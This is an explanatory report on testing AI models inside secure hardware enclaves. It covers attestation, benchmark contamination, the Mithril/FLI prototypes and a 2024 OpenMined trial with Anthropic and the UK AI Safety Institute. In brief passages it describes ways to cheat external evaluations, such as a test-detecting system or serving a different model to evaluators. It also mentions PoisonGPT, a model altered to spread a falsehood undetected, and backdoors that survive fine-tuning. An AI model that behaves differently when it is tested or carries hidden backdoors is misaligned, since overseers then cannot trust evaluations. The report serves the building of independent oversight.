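# Testing AI Models Inside Secure Hardware: What the Governance Prototypes Have Shown

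## Why test an AI model inside secure hardware, and how does that work?

Companies that build large AI models now let outside organisations test some of them for dangerous abilities, hidden misbehaviour or gaps in the safeguards. The outside organisation, called the evaluator, supplies the questions and wants a result that others will believe. The company, called the model owner, holds the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The evaluator and the model owner each have good reason to keep their own material from the other.

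Since late 2023, several groups have tried to get around this by running the model and the test together inside an enclave, also called a "trusted execution environment". An enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's operator can't read it. If the method works, the evaluator can independently test the model without holding its weights or showing the questions to its owner.

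### What each side has to hide

Most outside tests of proprietary models run through an API, an interface on the model owner's servers that receives the evaluator's questions and returns the model's answers. This is convenient, but it lets the model owner see the test, because the questions arrive in plain text on machines the owner controls. Some model owners offer "zero data retention", a promise to store nothing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, doubt that outsiders could verify such a promise, and they could not establish whether it applies to evaluators.

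Benchmark organisers already plan for this problem. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, requires zero data retention from every company whose models it tests. It concedes that tasks may still leak over time, so it calls the set it uses for these tests "semi-private". That set has 120 tasks, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and another 120 stay fully private for the final scoring of its competition. According to Bucknall and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the semi-private set because of concern about leaks.

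The obvious alternative is for the model owner to give the evaluator the weights to run on its own machines. This is easy when the weights are already public, but with a proprietary model it means giving an outsider a file that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce and that a thief could use for any purpose. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists model theft first among seven risks of outside testing. It describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access for fear of such losses and evaluators go without the information they need. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

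Bucknall and colleagues give this dilemma a precise form. Let $I_M$ be everything the model owner knows and $I_E$ everything the evaluator knows. Each has a private set, $P_M \subset I_M$ and $P_E \subset I_E$, that it wants to keep from the other. Each also requires something that the other has: the evaluator needs $R_E \subset I_M$ and the model owner needs $R_M \subset I_E$. A *mutual privacy problem* exists when both kinds of need run into the other side's secrets:

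$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

The evaluator wants access to the model from the model owner's private set, and often details of how the model works. The model owner has no real need to read the evaluator's questions, but it does need assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed bounds and is not, say, trying to extract the model. Model owners ordinarily get that assurance by watching the evaluation, which exposes the questions. An enclave can, in principle, provide the assurance without the owner watching. The definition describes this use well because it deliberately counts assurances as a kind of information.

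### What a leaked question is worth

If a model has seen the test questions in training, its score is poor evidence of its ability, a problem researchers call benchmark contamination. To measure the effect, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small language models from scratch on text that included between zero and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics with 5,000 test problems. Up to about ten copies, the models scored close to those that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. The whole gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, because the models had memorised solutions and learned little or no mathematics.

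In the study, one copy of a test in a huge training corpus raised the score only a little, and further training on fresh text reduced that effect. But the largest model had only 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Repeated exposure is a more serious worry, whether a company trains on the questions deliberately or keeps training on its own logs.

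A model owner can also raise a test score without having the exact questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of one model, varying only the share of Arena conversations in the training mix, and compared each with a Llama model of similar size on 500 hard questions drawn from the Arena. The model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. The results call for some caution because another AI model did the judging and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. Still, the higher win rate looks much more like the result of practice on Arena questions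 than general improvement, since the MMLU score did not rise.

The same study found that Meta had tested 27 private model variants on the Arena before it released Llama 4. Secret questions would not have prevented this, because a company that can enter many variants and publish only the best result can raise its score without seeing the questions in advance.

There are two further reasons for secrecy. Some tests probe for knowledge of cyberattacks or weapons, and their questions are themselves hazardous. Also, knowing how a test works can be as useful for cheating as knowing its questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in certain cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to infer that an official emissions test was under way. Outside the test, the emission controls underperformed. An AI company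 could cheat more simply, because it usually knows when a test is happening and it operates the system under test. It could serve one version of the model to the evaluator and another to its customers.

Keeping the questions secret does not guard against that last possibility, because an evaluator who works through an API cannot tell which model produced the answers.

### Secrecy, and proof of what ran

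A useful enclave therefore has to provide what Trask and colleagues call privacy and veracity. In their example, a customer rents a computer from a host, usually a cloud company. The host could read whatever the customer's program handles, which is a failure of privacy. It could also run a different program, or none, and send back invented results, which is a failure of veracity.

Keeping a test secret doesn't prove which model ran, since a sealed machine might hide every question while running the wrong one. Proof doesn't require secrecy either, because a fully public computation might show exactly what ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) observes that repeating a test on enclaves from several manufacturers strengthens the proof but weakens secrecy. Readers can rely on whichever manufacturer they trust, but a single broken enclave is enough to leak the weights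 or the questions.

There are other ways to get these guarantees besides hardware. A neutral intermediary could see everything and report only the result, if both parties could agree on one and the model owner would give up that much control. Cryptographers can also build zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system for AI models as orders of magnitude slower. Enclaves run nearly ordinary software on commercially available chips, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

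### Inside an enclave

At the factory, the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key and a matching public key. The chip can sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The manufacturer publishes certificates that authenticate each chip's public key, so a remote customer can establish that a signature came from a genuine chip and not from software imitating one. All the later steps depend on this check. If the secrets leak, or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, a forger can imitate an enclave perfectly.

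When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how an encryption engine encrypts data on the way into memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. Software inside the enclave encrypts any data written to disk. A technician at the host who removed the memory chips should find only unreadable data, although researchers have broken protections of this kind before.

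Encryption keeps the host out of an enclave but doesn't protect against a bad program inside it. If the enclave runs a remote-login service, an administrator can log in and change the code. If it runs uninspected software, that software may copy the data and send it elsewhere. The enclave's builders therefore strip down its operating system, removing support for a keyboard, screen and remote login, and restrict what applications may send out. They then have to convince a remote customer that the machine is running only this stripped-down system.

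An enclave identifies the software it runs by measuring it. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a piece of software so that changing even one character of the software gives a different number. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software measures the next before passing control to it, from the firmware through the core of the operating system to the application. Together with the hardware, these layers form the trusted computing base, which is everything that must behave correctly for the guarantees to hold. A flaw in any one layer can therefore undo the protection provided by the rest.

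The chip then signs a report of the measurements, and this signed report is called the attestation. It also contains a public key that the enclave generated at start-up. Without this key, a dishonest host could show the customer a valid report from a real enclave and then send the customer's data to another machine.

Before sending anything secret, the customer checks three things:

1. The signature must lead back, through the certificates, to the chip's manufacturer.
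2. The report must be fresh. The customer sends a random number beforehand and looks for it in the report, so that the host cannot replay an old one.
3. Every measurement must match the value the customer expects.

Only if all of this succeeds does the customer release the data. Schnabl and colleagues write the release out for a model owner with a model $M$ and an enclave whose public key is $pk$:

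$$(k, c) \leftarrow \mathrm{Encapsulate}(pk), \qquad c_M \leftarrow \mathrm{Encrypt}(k, M)$$

The model owner generates a one-time key $k$ and a locked copy of it, $c$, that only the enclave can open. The owner encrypts the model with $k$ and sends the encrypted model together with $c$. The host carries both across its network but cannot read them.

The third check is difficult because a measurement is just a long number. By itself, it shows only that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software, and the customer still has to know which one. Publishing the source code isn't enough, because compiling the same code twice often produces slightly different files, if only because of a timestamp, and different files have different measurements. A reproducible build avoids this by ensuring that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. A customer can then read the code, build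 it, compute the measurement and compare it with the enclave's. Most customers will leave this to somebody they trust, which is a limited weakness because every honest person who rebuilds the software gets the same measurement. As Trask and colleagues point out, one person publishing a mismatch is therefore enough to expose a substitution.

Reproducible builds do not cover the lowest layers, which are the processor's microcode and the firmware of its security unit. These are closed-source, so customers have to take the manufacturer's word for them. Trask and colleagues think this is tolerable because the same manufacturer already vouches for the signatures, and because these layers are identical for every customer, so a host cannot use them to single out one victim. Overall, they claim only that enclaves would force the host and the chip's manufacturer to collude in order to cheat. That is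 less reassuring when the host and the model owner belong to the same company.

### From one customer to two

The enclave described so far protects a single customer from a host, but a test involves two customers who distrust each other and share one machine. Trask and colleagues introduce this case with an old puzzle from cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other what they own.

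Say Ana has 3 million and Ben has 5 million. They agree on a very short program whose code both can read. It takes one number from each of them, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Ana rents a machine and starts the program in an enclave. Each of them then requests an attestation and checks it against the measurement of the program they agreed on. Ben does not have to trust Ana, because renting the machine gives her no special power except to switch it off. If she had started a version that also emailed her Ben's balance, the measurement would have been different and Ben would have sent nothing. Once both attestations match, they upload their numbers, and the enclave returns "Ben".

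This requires no new hardware. The attestation that protected a customer from the host also protects Ana and Ben from each other, because both can verify the program before either gives it a secret. Ana still learns from the result that Ben has more than 3 million. If the program let her try again with 4 million, then 6 million, she could narrow down how much he has. They therefore have to agree on what comes out of the enclave, and how often, as carefully as on what goes in.

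In an AI test, the model's weights and the evaluator's questions take the place of the two bank balances. The agreed program puts the questions to the model, scores the answers and releases, for example, only the overall score. The millionaires' program was short and public, but a model owner's code for running its model may be a trade secret, and so may an evaluator's scoring method. Each side is then supposed to approve a program that it cannot fully read.

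Trask and colleagues propose breaking the secret code into pieces too basic to need hiding. Much of a model's code consists of calls to mathematical functions in public libraries such as PyTorch, and most of those functions cannot send data anywhere. The model owner could black out the parts it considers sensitive, while software in the enclave confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list. The evaluator would not learn how the model works, but would know that the hidden code cannot send out the questions. This is difficult in practice, and the engineers behind the 2026 test of Google's model could not rewrite all of its code in this form.

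Four demonstrations have put parts of this scheme into practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes the earliest, in which the nonprofit and the start-up Mithril Security packaged a model so that a borrower could run it on the borrower's machines without gaining access to the weights. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 test that the nonprofit OpenMined ran in an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using a small public model and five rows of data in place of real confidential material. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge ran standard benchmarks on a compressed Llama model in an enclave and designed a way to tie the published score to the model that people later use. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's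 first double-blind AI evaluations*, by Isaac, Messing and Lum, announced that outside evaluators had put confidential questions to a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside an enclave on Google's cloud.

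## What did the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security build?

The earliest of the four demonstrations came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and Mithril Security, a Paris start-up that built privacy software around enclaves. They published two prototypes to show that hardware could enforce rules about AI that otherwise depend on trusting a company. AIGovTool, from November 2023, lets a company lease out a model while keeping control of its weights. AICert, from July 2024, produces a certificate that ties a model to the code and data used to train it. An audit could use something from each, but neither project tested an AI model, and neither had an outside evaluator, a set of test questions or a score.

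### Leasing a model without giving up the weights

AIGovTool involves three parties. The "custodian" owns the model. The "borrower" hosts the model on its own machines, but the custodian does not trust the borrower with the weights. End users send their queries to the borrower's server. The Future of Life Institute imagined the United States leasing advanced models to allied countries in this way.

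The prototype ran on SGX (Software Guard Extensions), Intel's technology for running a single program, rather than a whole operating system, inside an enclave. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes the procedure. The borrower starts the enclave with no model in it. The enclave then sends an attestation to the custodian's server, and the custodian releases the encrypted model only if the attestation passes.

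From then on, the custodian controls how much anyone uses the model. Before every answer, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the end user has requests left. The custodian sets the allowance at the start and can extend it later. It can also stop the enclave from answering by shutting down that server, which makes the check fail. The borrower can't remove these controls, because altered code would fail the attestation and never receive the model. Restarting the enclave doesn't get around them either, because it starts empty.

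The partners present the request count as a way for the custodian to know how much computing the borrower does. That is reasonable for a model that does about the same work on every request. The count would be a poor guide for a language model, which may produce a single word for one request and many pages for the next.

The demonstration used COVID-Net, a small image-recognition network that checks chest X-rays for signs of Covid-19. Mithril ran it on a third-generation Intel Xeon processor and published instructions for running the tool on rented SGX machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Neither partner gave speed measurements for AIGovTool. The closest figures are for BlindAI, the earlier Mithril server software on which AIGovTool runs. *How to reconcile AI and privacy* (Huynh, 2022), a presentation by Mithril's chief executive, compared the speed of four models inside and outside an enclave.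 The slowdown ranged from 2% for an object detector to 20% for a speech model, and BERT, a text model, took 58 milliseconds instead of 50. Those tests predate the budget check, which adds a round trip to the custodian's server before each answer.

A slowdown of that size would hardly matter. The larger difficulty is that SGX covers only ordinary processors, while large language models need graphics processors (GPUs) to run at a useful speed. In *Mithril Security Summer Update*, a 2024 review of the company's projects, Millet called it "quite unrealistic" to use BlindAI with models such as GPT or Claude. The Future of Life Institute also conceded that AIGovTool was not necessarily ready to deploy, given this performance limit and the need for countermeasures against certain hardware attacks.

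Those attacks are a serious problem for a lease because the untrusted party has the machine in its own building. Mithril Security's *Threat model* for BlindAI excludes attacks that open up the chip and physical side-channel attacks, in which someone with access to the hardware infers secrets from signals such as its power consumption. These exclusions are sensible when a reputable cloud company guards the server, but a borrower could attempt both kinds of attack. Control of the machine's software may also be enough. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered weights from a very small network in an SGX enclave without touching the hardware. AIGovTool therefore makes theft much harder than shipping an ordinary copy would, but its protection of the weights is weakest when the borrower holds the machine, which is the situation it was designed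 for.

### What Quarkslab reviewed

According to the Future of Life Institute's announcement, Quarkslab, a French security firm, audited BlindAI. Mithril hired the firm itself, and the work lasted 40 days between January and March 2023. The auditors surveyed known attacks on SGX, drew up a threat model and tested the server side of BlindAI. Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023) report eight findings, one of low severity and seven for information only, and "nothing critical or exploitable in the end".

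The low-severity finding was that someone could exhaust the server's memory by uploading many models. In its reply to the review, *BlindAI Core Security Assessment* (2023), Mithril Security explains that it has since restricted uploads to administrators. It also points out that SGX is meant to keep a service's contents secret and unaltered, not to keep the service running. Most of the other findings concerned error handling and outside software libraries. In response to a finding about one library, Mithril explains that ordinary web-server software assumes the operating system is trustworthy, but for an enclave the operating system may be the attacker. The company had therefore chosen a small, little-used library that its engineers could read through, and it accepted that this library probably had more undiscovered bugs than a popular one.

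This is a good result for BlindAI, but the audit was limited in scope. Quarkslab looked at one early version, v0.0.2. It did not examine the client, the program on the user's side that checks the attestation, and Goudarzi and colleagues warned that the client could easily become an entry point for attackers. The review also ended before Mithril set up the AIGovTool repository in July 2023, so the auditors cannot have examined the request budget or the off-switch. Mithril's account of the audit became more favorable over time. In 2023 Lauverjat wrote for the company, in *BlindAI Passes an Independent Security Audit by Quarkslab*, that the auditors had found no major issues. A year later Millet wrote that they had found no vulnerabilities, although they had listed one.

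### Certifying how a model was made

The second prototype addresses a different kind of dishonesty, in which a company misdescribes how it trained a model. Outsiders can't check the company's account by repeating the training, because two runs usually give different weights even with identical code and data, and a large run is too expensive to repeat. Mithril had shown why this matters in an earlier demonstration called PoisonGPT. It altered a public language model to spread a falsehood, and standard benchmarks did not reveal the change.

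*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) proposes a "Secure AI Bill of Materials". In manufacturing, a bill of materials lists the parts in a product. The AI version lists the code, data, procedure and computing power that went into a model, with a cryptographic proof attached. A model builder trains the model, and a verifier wants to check a claim about it.

AICert produces this document with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers that stores measurements in registers and signs them. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes the steps, which in simplified form are:

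1. The builder enters a command that starts a cloud machine with Mithril's operating system on it. As the machine boots, the TPM records measurements of the firmware and software.
2. AICert's server hashes the training inputs and puts the result in another register.
3. A standard open-source program called Axolotl fine-tunes the model, which means that it trains an existing model further on new data.
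4. The server hashes the finished weights and registers that hash too.
5. The TPM signs the whole set of registers, and the builder receives the signed record as a certificate.

*AICert*, a copy of the project's instructions in the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, includes a sample run. It fine-tunes TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 2,000 example instructions, using an Azure machine with an Nvidia A100 GPU. The builder must name an exact version of both the model and the dataset, and the training program has no outside connection, so it can't fetch anything else. Mithril lists "no slowdown" during training as a feature but gives no measurements.

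Anyone with the certificate can run a command that checks the signature, compares the software measurements with the expected ones, and lists the model, dataset, settings and computing power. They can then compare the hashes with their own copies of the data and weights. Someone who can use the model only through an API can't check the weights this way because they have no copy to hash.

AICert uses a TPM, which records which software started but does not encrypt the machine's memory. It is therefore also not an enclave in the sense of the previous section, although Mithril uses the word. On Azure, the TPM is virtual and the cloud company provides it. Mithril Security tells users that they must trust the cloud provider and also trust or inspect AICert's own code, whereas Aguirre and Millet write that modern hardware makes such proofs possible "without relying on a trusted third party". With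 the certificate, users no longer have to take the model builder's word. This helps much more when the builder is a small company renting machines from Microsoft than when the builder owns the cloud.

The partners also overstate what a certificate proves. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier can attest that the fine-tuning used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger). Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* explains that the tool does not inspect the code or data for such threats. A certificate proves that a particular dataset was used, but someone still has to check what the dataset contains. The proof also covers nothing before the fine-tuning. If TinyLlama already had a backdoor when the sample run started, the certificate would record the compromised model's hash without revealing the backdoor.

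Aguirre and Millet acknowledge most of the other limits. AICert worked only on Azure, only for fine-tuning and only with data already public online. No third party had audited it, and nobody had tested its resistance to attack. In *AIBoMGen*, a paper from Ghent University, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) write that AICert strongly protects the platform but gives only a coarse view of what happens during training. Their own system produces a similar bill of materials without special hardware, but everyone has to trust the training platform, which they suggest a government consumer-protection agency could back. The comparison is fair, even though they are promoting a competing design, because AICert's users already trust whoever runs the machine.

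### What became of the code

The partners released both prototypes as open source, and neither seems to have been developed much further. Mithril's article introducing AIGovTool describes BlindAI, which it is built on, as no longer maintained. The project page reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *BlindAI* warns against using BlindAI for sensitive data. According to Ecosyste.ms, nobody changed AIGovTool's code between 30 November 2023, the day of the announcement, and April 2025. The last change to AICert recorded by May 2025 was on 25 June 2024, four weeks before its announcement. RAND nevertheless lists AICert among commercial off-the-shelf solutions, while noting that it was still under development and unfit for production as of August 2025.

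Early in 2024, Mithril announced that it would put its resources into LaVague, a tool for automating tasks on websites. That summer, Millet still promised a version of AIGovTool for GPUs, joint ownership of a model by several parties, and a switch that would slow a model down instead of stopping it. Sifted's *H Company quietly acquires open-source AI agents startup* (2025) reports that H Company, a Paris developer of AI agents, bought Mithril in the second half of 2024 and that Mithril's founder later left. In Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (2025), H's chief executive, Charles Kantor, said that H had bought Mithril mainly for its security work and the people who did it.

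### The missing evaluator

AIGovTool is useful for an audit because it protects the model owner, who can let the model run on someone else's machine while keeping the weights hidden and capping the number of queries. The cap helps in an audit as well as a lease, because copying a model by studying its answers takes many queries, and the owner can enforce the limit without reading the questions.

The design would work less well for an evaluator who took the end user's place. The custodian supplies the program in the enclave, and that program contacts the custodian before every answer. The evaluator would have to read the code and check the attestation to be sure that the program did not send the questions to the custodian along with the budget check. Mithril's published procedure includes only the custodian's check of the attestation. The off-switch is central to a controlled lease, but in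 an audit it would let the model owner end the test after a few bad answers.

AICert would contribute evidence about where a model came from. Aguirre and Millet worry that companies train models on the test questions, which a complete record of the training data would expose. For now, AICert's record covers only fine-tuning, so it would miss any test questions the model saw in its original training. The verifier also has to see the data to search it, which few owners of proprietary models would allow.

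Even together, the two tools can't perform an audit. They run on different hardware, and neither has a component that takes in confidential questions, scores the answers and releases a result that both sides have agreed to. As a step in that direction, Mithril Security lists "benchmark linking" among the features "coming soon". It would cryptographically tie a model's weights to the specific benchmarks run on it, but the feature list in the last recorded version of the code does not mention it.

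## What did the 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute show?

OpenMined builds software for studying data its owners won't release. In 2024 it ran a trial with staff from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and is now called the AI Security Institute. Anthropic played the model owner and the institute played the evaluator, a role that Mithril's prototypes lacked. Together they put a model and some test questions into one enclave, ran the test and got a result back.

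The trial used a public model and public data, so neither side put its secrets at risk. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, replaced the institute's confidential tests. The partners already assumed that an enclave could keep a computation confidential. Trask and colleagues explain in their report on the trial that they wanted to know whether two organisations with different ideas about what must stay private could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement. To their knowledge, nobody had yet tried this for an AI evaluation with an enclave on NVIDIA's H100, the GPU they used.

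### Structured transparency

The trial put into practice an idea that several OpenMined researchers had helped to formulate four years earlier. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that enforce preset rules about who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it. Its examples include the secret ballot, which reveals how many votes each candidate received but not how any individual voted, and the bomb-sniffing dog, which can clear a bag without revealing what else is in it.

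Ordinary ways of sharing information are much less precise, and the 2020 paper gives three reasons. The "copy problem" is that whoever receives a copy can use it for anything. The "bundling problem" is that it is hard to share one fact without sharing others. For example, showing a driver's licence to prove your age also reveals everything else on the card. A trusted third party could look at everything and pass on only the relevant fact, but then somebody has to watch the third party, which is the "recursive oversight problem". All three problems arise in AI testing, whether the evaluator works through an API, receives the weights or relies on a neutral intermediary.

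The same paper divides structured transparency into five components and illustrates each with the example of a posted letter. The last column of the table below matches them to the 2024 trial.

| Component | What it provides | In a letter | In the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Whoever processes the information can't read it | The envelope | Encrypted transfer and memory |
| Output privacy | The recipient can't work back from the result to the inputs | Leaving sensitive matters out of the text | Review of what the test code returns |
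| Input verification | The recipient can check where the information came from | The signature | Each asset comes from its owner's server |
| Output verification | The recipient can check how it was processed | The wax seal | Attestation |
| Flow governance | Those with a stake control any change to the rules | A safe with a combination lock | Approval by both parties |

An enclave provides input privacy and output verification. The other components depend largely on the software around the enclave and on the people who use it.

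### PySyft and mock assets

That software was PySyft, OpenMined's open-source Python library. An organisation with private data or a private model loads it onto a PySyft server, called a Datasite. The tutorial in OpenMined's *PySyft* compares a Datasite to a website that returns answers instead of files. Outsiders can't open the real version of any asset on the server, but they can open a mock version with the same structure and invented contents.

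The tutorial uses medical records from breast cancer patients. A researcher wants to know how the average radius of the cell nuclei differs between benign and malignant tumours. The researcher writes a short function, tries it on the mock records to check that it runs, and submits it for approval. The averages from the mock records are meaningless because the numbers are made up. Once the data's owner approves the function, the server runs it on the real records and returns only the two averages.

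The researcher can attach policies to the code, and PySyft enforces them. According to OpenMined's guide *Syft Code Policies*, an input policy ties the code to one named asset, so nobody can get a function approved for one dataset and run it on another. An output policy can limit the number of runs. In the millionaires' puzzle, a limit of one run would stop Ana from narrowing down Ben's fortune with repeated guesses.

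Such policies don't establish that the code is harmless. A function allowed to run only once could still return a model's weights under the label "score". In its guide, OpenMined therefore expects the owner to review code by hand, although the owner can also write further policies, such as one that releases only aggregated results.

PySyft had already seen some use on real private data. The Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and online companies formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand, sponsored a project that let four outside researchers query data from the video site Dailymotion and the social network LinkedIn. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports one of the project's findings, that Dailymotion's recommendation system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. At that stage,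 OpenMined warned in *OpenMined*, an entry in the UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques, that PySyft was not ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

In the Dailymotion project, only the company had information to protect, so the computation could run on the company's own server. In an AI test, both sides have secrets, so the 2024 trial added an enclave, a third location that neither side could look into.

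### How the test ran

Anthropic and the institute each set up a PySyft server on a small cluster of ordinary machines. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined two chips. An AMD processor used a feature called SEV-SNP to encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine, and the H100, the first GPU to support enclaves, did the heavy computation. *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two chips encrypt whatever passes between them, so the data is never readable on the way. Mithril's BlindAI had been impractical for large language models because it was restricted to ordinary processors, and this pairing removes that restriction.

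The two organisations also had to change their firewall settings so that their servers and the enclave could communicate. The test itself then went through these steps:

1. Each organisation loads its asset onto its own server, with a mock version beside it.
2. A researcher from either organisation inspects the mock assets and writes the test code in Python. The code may import any outside software package.
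3. The researcher submits the code, together with policies on what it may use, how it may run and who receives the result.
4. Both organisations read the code and the policies. They can also check the enclave's attestation, and they sign the code if they are satisfied. A shared log records every action.
5. The servers send the real model and the real questions to the enclave over encrypted channels.
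6. The enclave runs the approved code and releases the result to the authorised parties. In the trial, only the researcher who had started the test received it.
7. The enclave shuts down and removes whatever data remains.

Reviewers at both organisations saw all the code but none of the other side's data. Either side could stop the test by refusing to sign. Beers and Toner note that model owners have had this veto in every OpenMined deployment so far.

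The participants still had to trust several companies. AMD and NVIDIA made the chips and held the keys behind the attestation. Services run by NVIDIA and Microsoft checked the attestation. Trask and colleagues point out that anyone could run such a service, but its users would have to trust whoever ran it. In the trial, Microsoft both supplied the machine and helped certify it, which weakens the protection against a dishonest host. The participants did not have to trust whoever rented the machine, so either of them could have hosted the enclave in its own cloud account.

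### Twenty-eight minutes

Trask and colleagues set out to judge the method by how much the participants trusted its security, how much time and labour it took, and how long each organisation needed to get internal permission. They published figures only for the time the process took. With everyone on one call, the participants needed 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write the test, approve it and get the result. They spent 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total, waiting for the assets to reach the enclave, the code to run and the result to come back. They spent the other 27 minutes or so writing and agreeing on a short program.

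Beers and Toner instead write that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and data were in the enclave. That is consistent with 71 seconds, but it would be an unusual way to describe it, so the two figures may refer to different runs. The 71-second figure comes from the people who ran the trial and is probably the better one.

The trial showed that staff from an AI company and a government institute, working on separate servers, could agree on a computation and have an enclave run it, while each kept the power to block it. Before the trial, this arrangement was mostly a proposal. Trask and colleagues call the timing a baseline for operational performance, and they want future research to find ways to avoid the half-hour of negotiation.

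In their 2026 paper on the test of Google's Gemini model, Trask and colleagues cite the trial when they write that the main bottleneck is now legal agreement and code review, and no longer the computing overhead of enclaves. This may well be right, but the 2024 timings are weak evidence for it. A small model needs very little computing time to answer five questions, so human work was bound to take up nearly all of the 28 minutes. A serious test might put thousands of long questions to a model many times larger. The computing time would grow with the number of questions, while the reviewers would still have only one program to read.

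Human effort would grow because evaluators revise their tests. If every revision needs a new approval and each approval takes as long as it did in the trial, 20 revisions would keep everyone on a call for about nine hours. That would be tolerable for a major audit before a model's release, but not for exploratory work, in which an evaluator reads a few answers, changes the questions and tries again. Approving a whole class of tests in advance might help, but it would give reviewers less control over each test.

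Participants spent some of the 27 minutes understanding the enclave itself. They reported that the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail, and asked for something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without showing the certificates behind it. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who had led work on an earlier OpenMined platform, describes the same difficulty. The designer interviewed AI companies, campaign groups, policy advisers and academics between 2021 and 2023, and concluded that collaborations struggled mainly with governance and with interpreting low-level security guarantees, even when the enclave worked. The case study is one person's account and has no measurements, but it doesn't depend on the trial's tiny workload, so in some ways it supports the bottleneck claim better than the timings do.

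A lock icon would save the participants from reading attestations, but they would have to trust whoever decides when the icon appears.

### What the trial left out

The most important simplification was that nothing in the trial was secret. Anyone can download GPT-2 and CAMEL-bio, so a leak would have done no harm, and probably nobody would have looked for one. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the enclave would have protected secret weights or questions. Five rows were also far too few to measure a model's knowledge of biology, and Trask and colleagues report no score.

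The procedure also revealed more than a real test could allow. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, the design of the network that the weights fill in. That was harmless with GPT-2, whose architecture is public, but companies usually keep the architecture of their best models secret. Beers and Toner report that Anthropic could also read the institute's test code. The trial was designed to hide the questions but not the evaluator's method. OpenMined planned to hide the architecture with deferred execution, in which the researcher describes the operations to perform on a model and the system carries them out later. It was also working on ways for researchers to keep their code private.

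Trask and colleagues' description of GPU enclaves as still in public beta was out of date by the time they published in November 2024. Microsoft's *Preview* (2023) had invited customers in November 2023 to try Azure machines with the same combination of AMD and NVIDIA chips, and Hande's *General Availability* (2024) announced their full release on 24 September 2024. The trial may have run on the preview version. Either way, the technology was very new, and researchers had had much less time to attack it than to attack enclaves on ordinary processors.

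The partners did not measure how much the enclave slowed the test, which would have required running the same test with the protection switched off. They state that GPU enclaves slow computation by less than 5%, citing a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues at Phala Network and Fudan University. That study found a slowdown below 5% for most typical queries, but a larger one for smaller models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the smallest in the study, produced text almost 7% more slowly, and its first word took 19% longer to appear. The trial used GPT-2, which is much smaller than that, so the 5% figure probably doesn't apply to it. This matters little in practice, since Trask and colleagues attribute most of the 71 seconds to immature software, which they expect ordinary engineering to fix.

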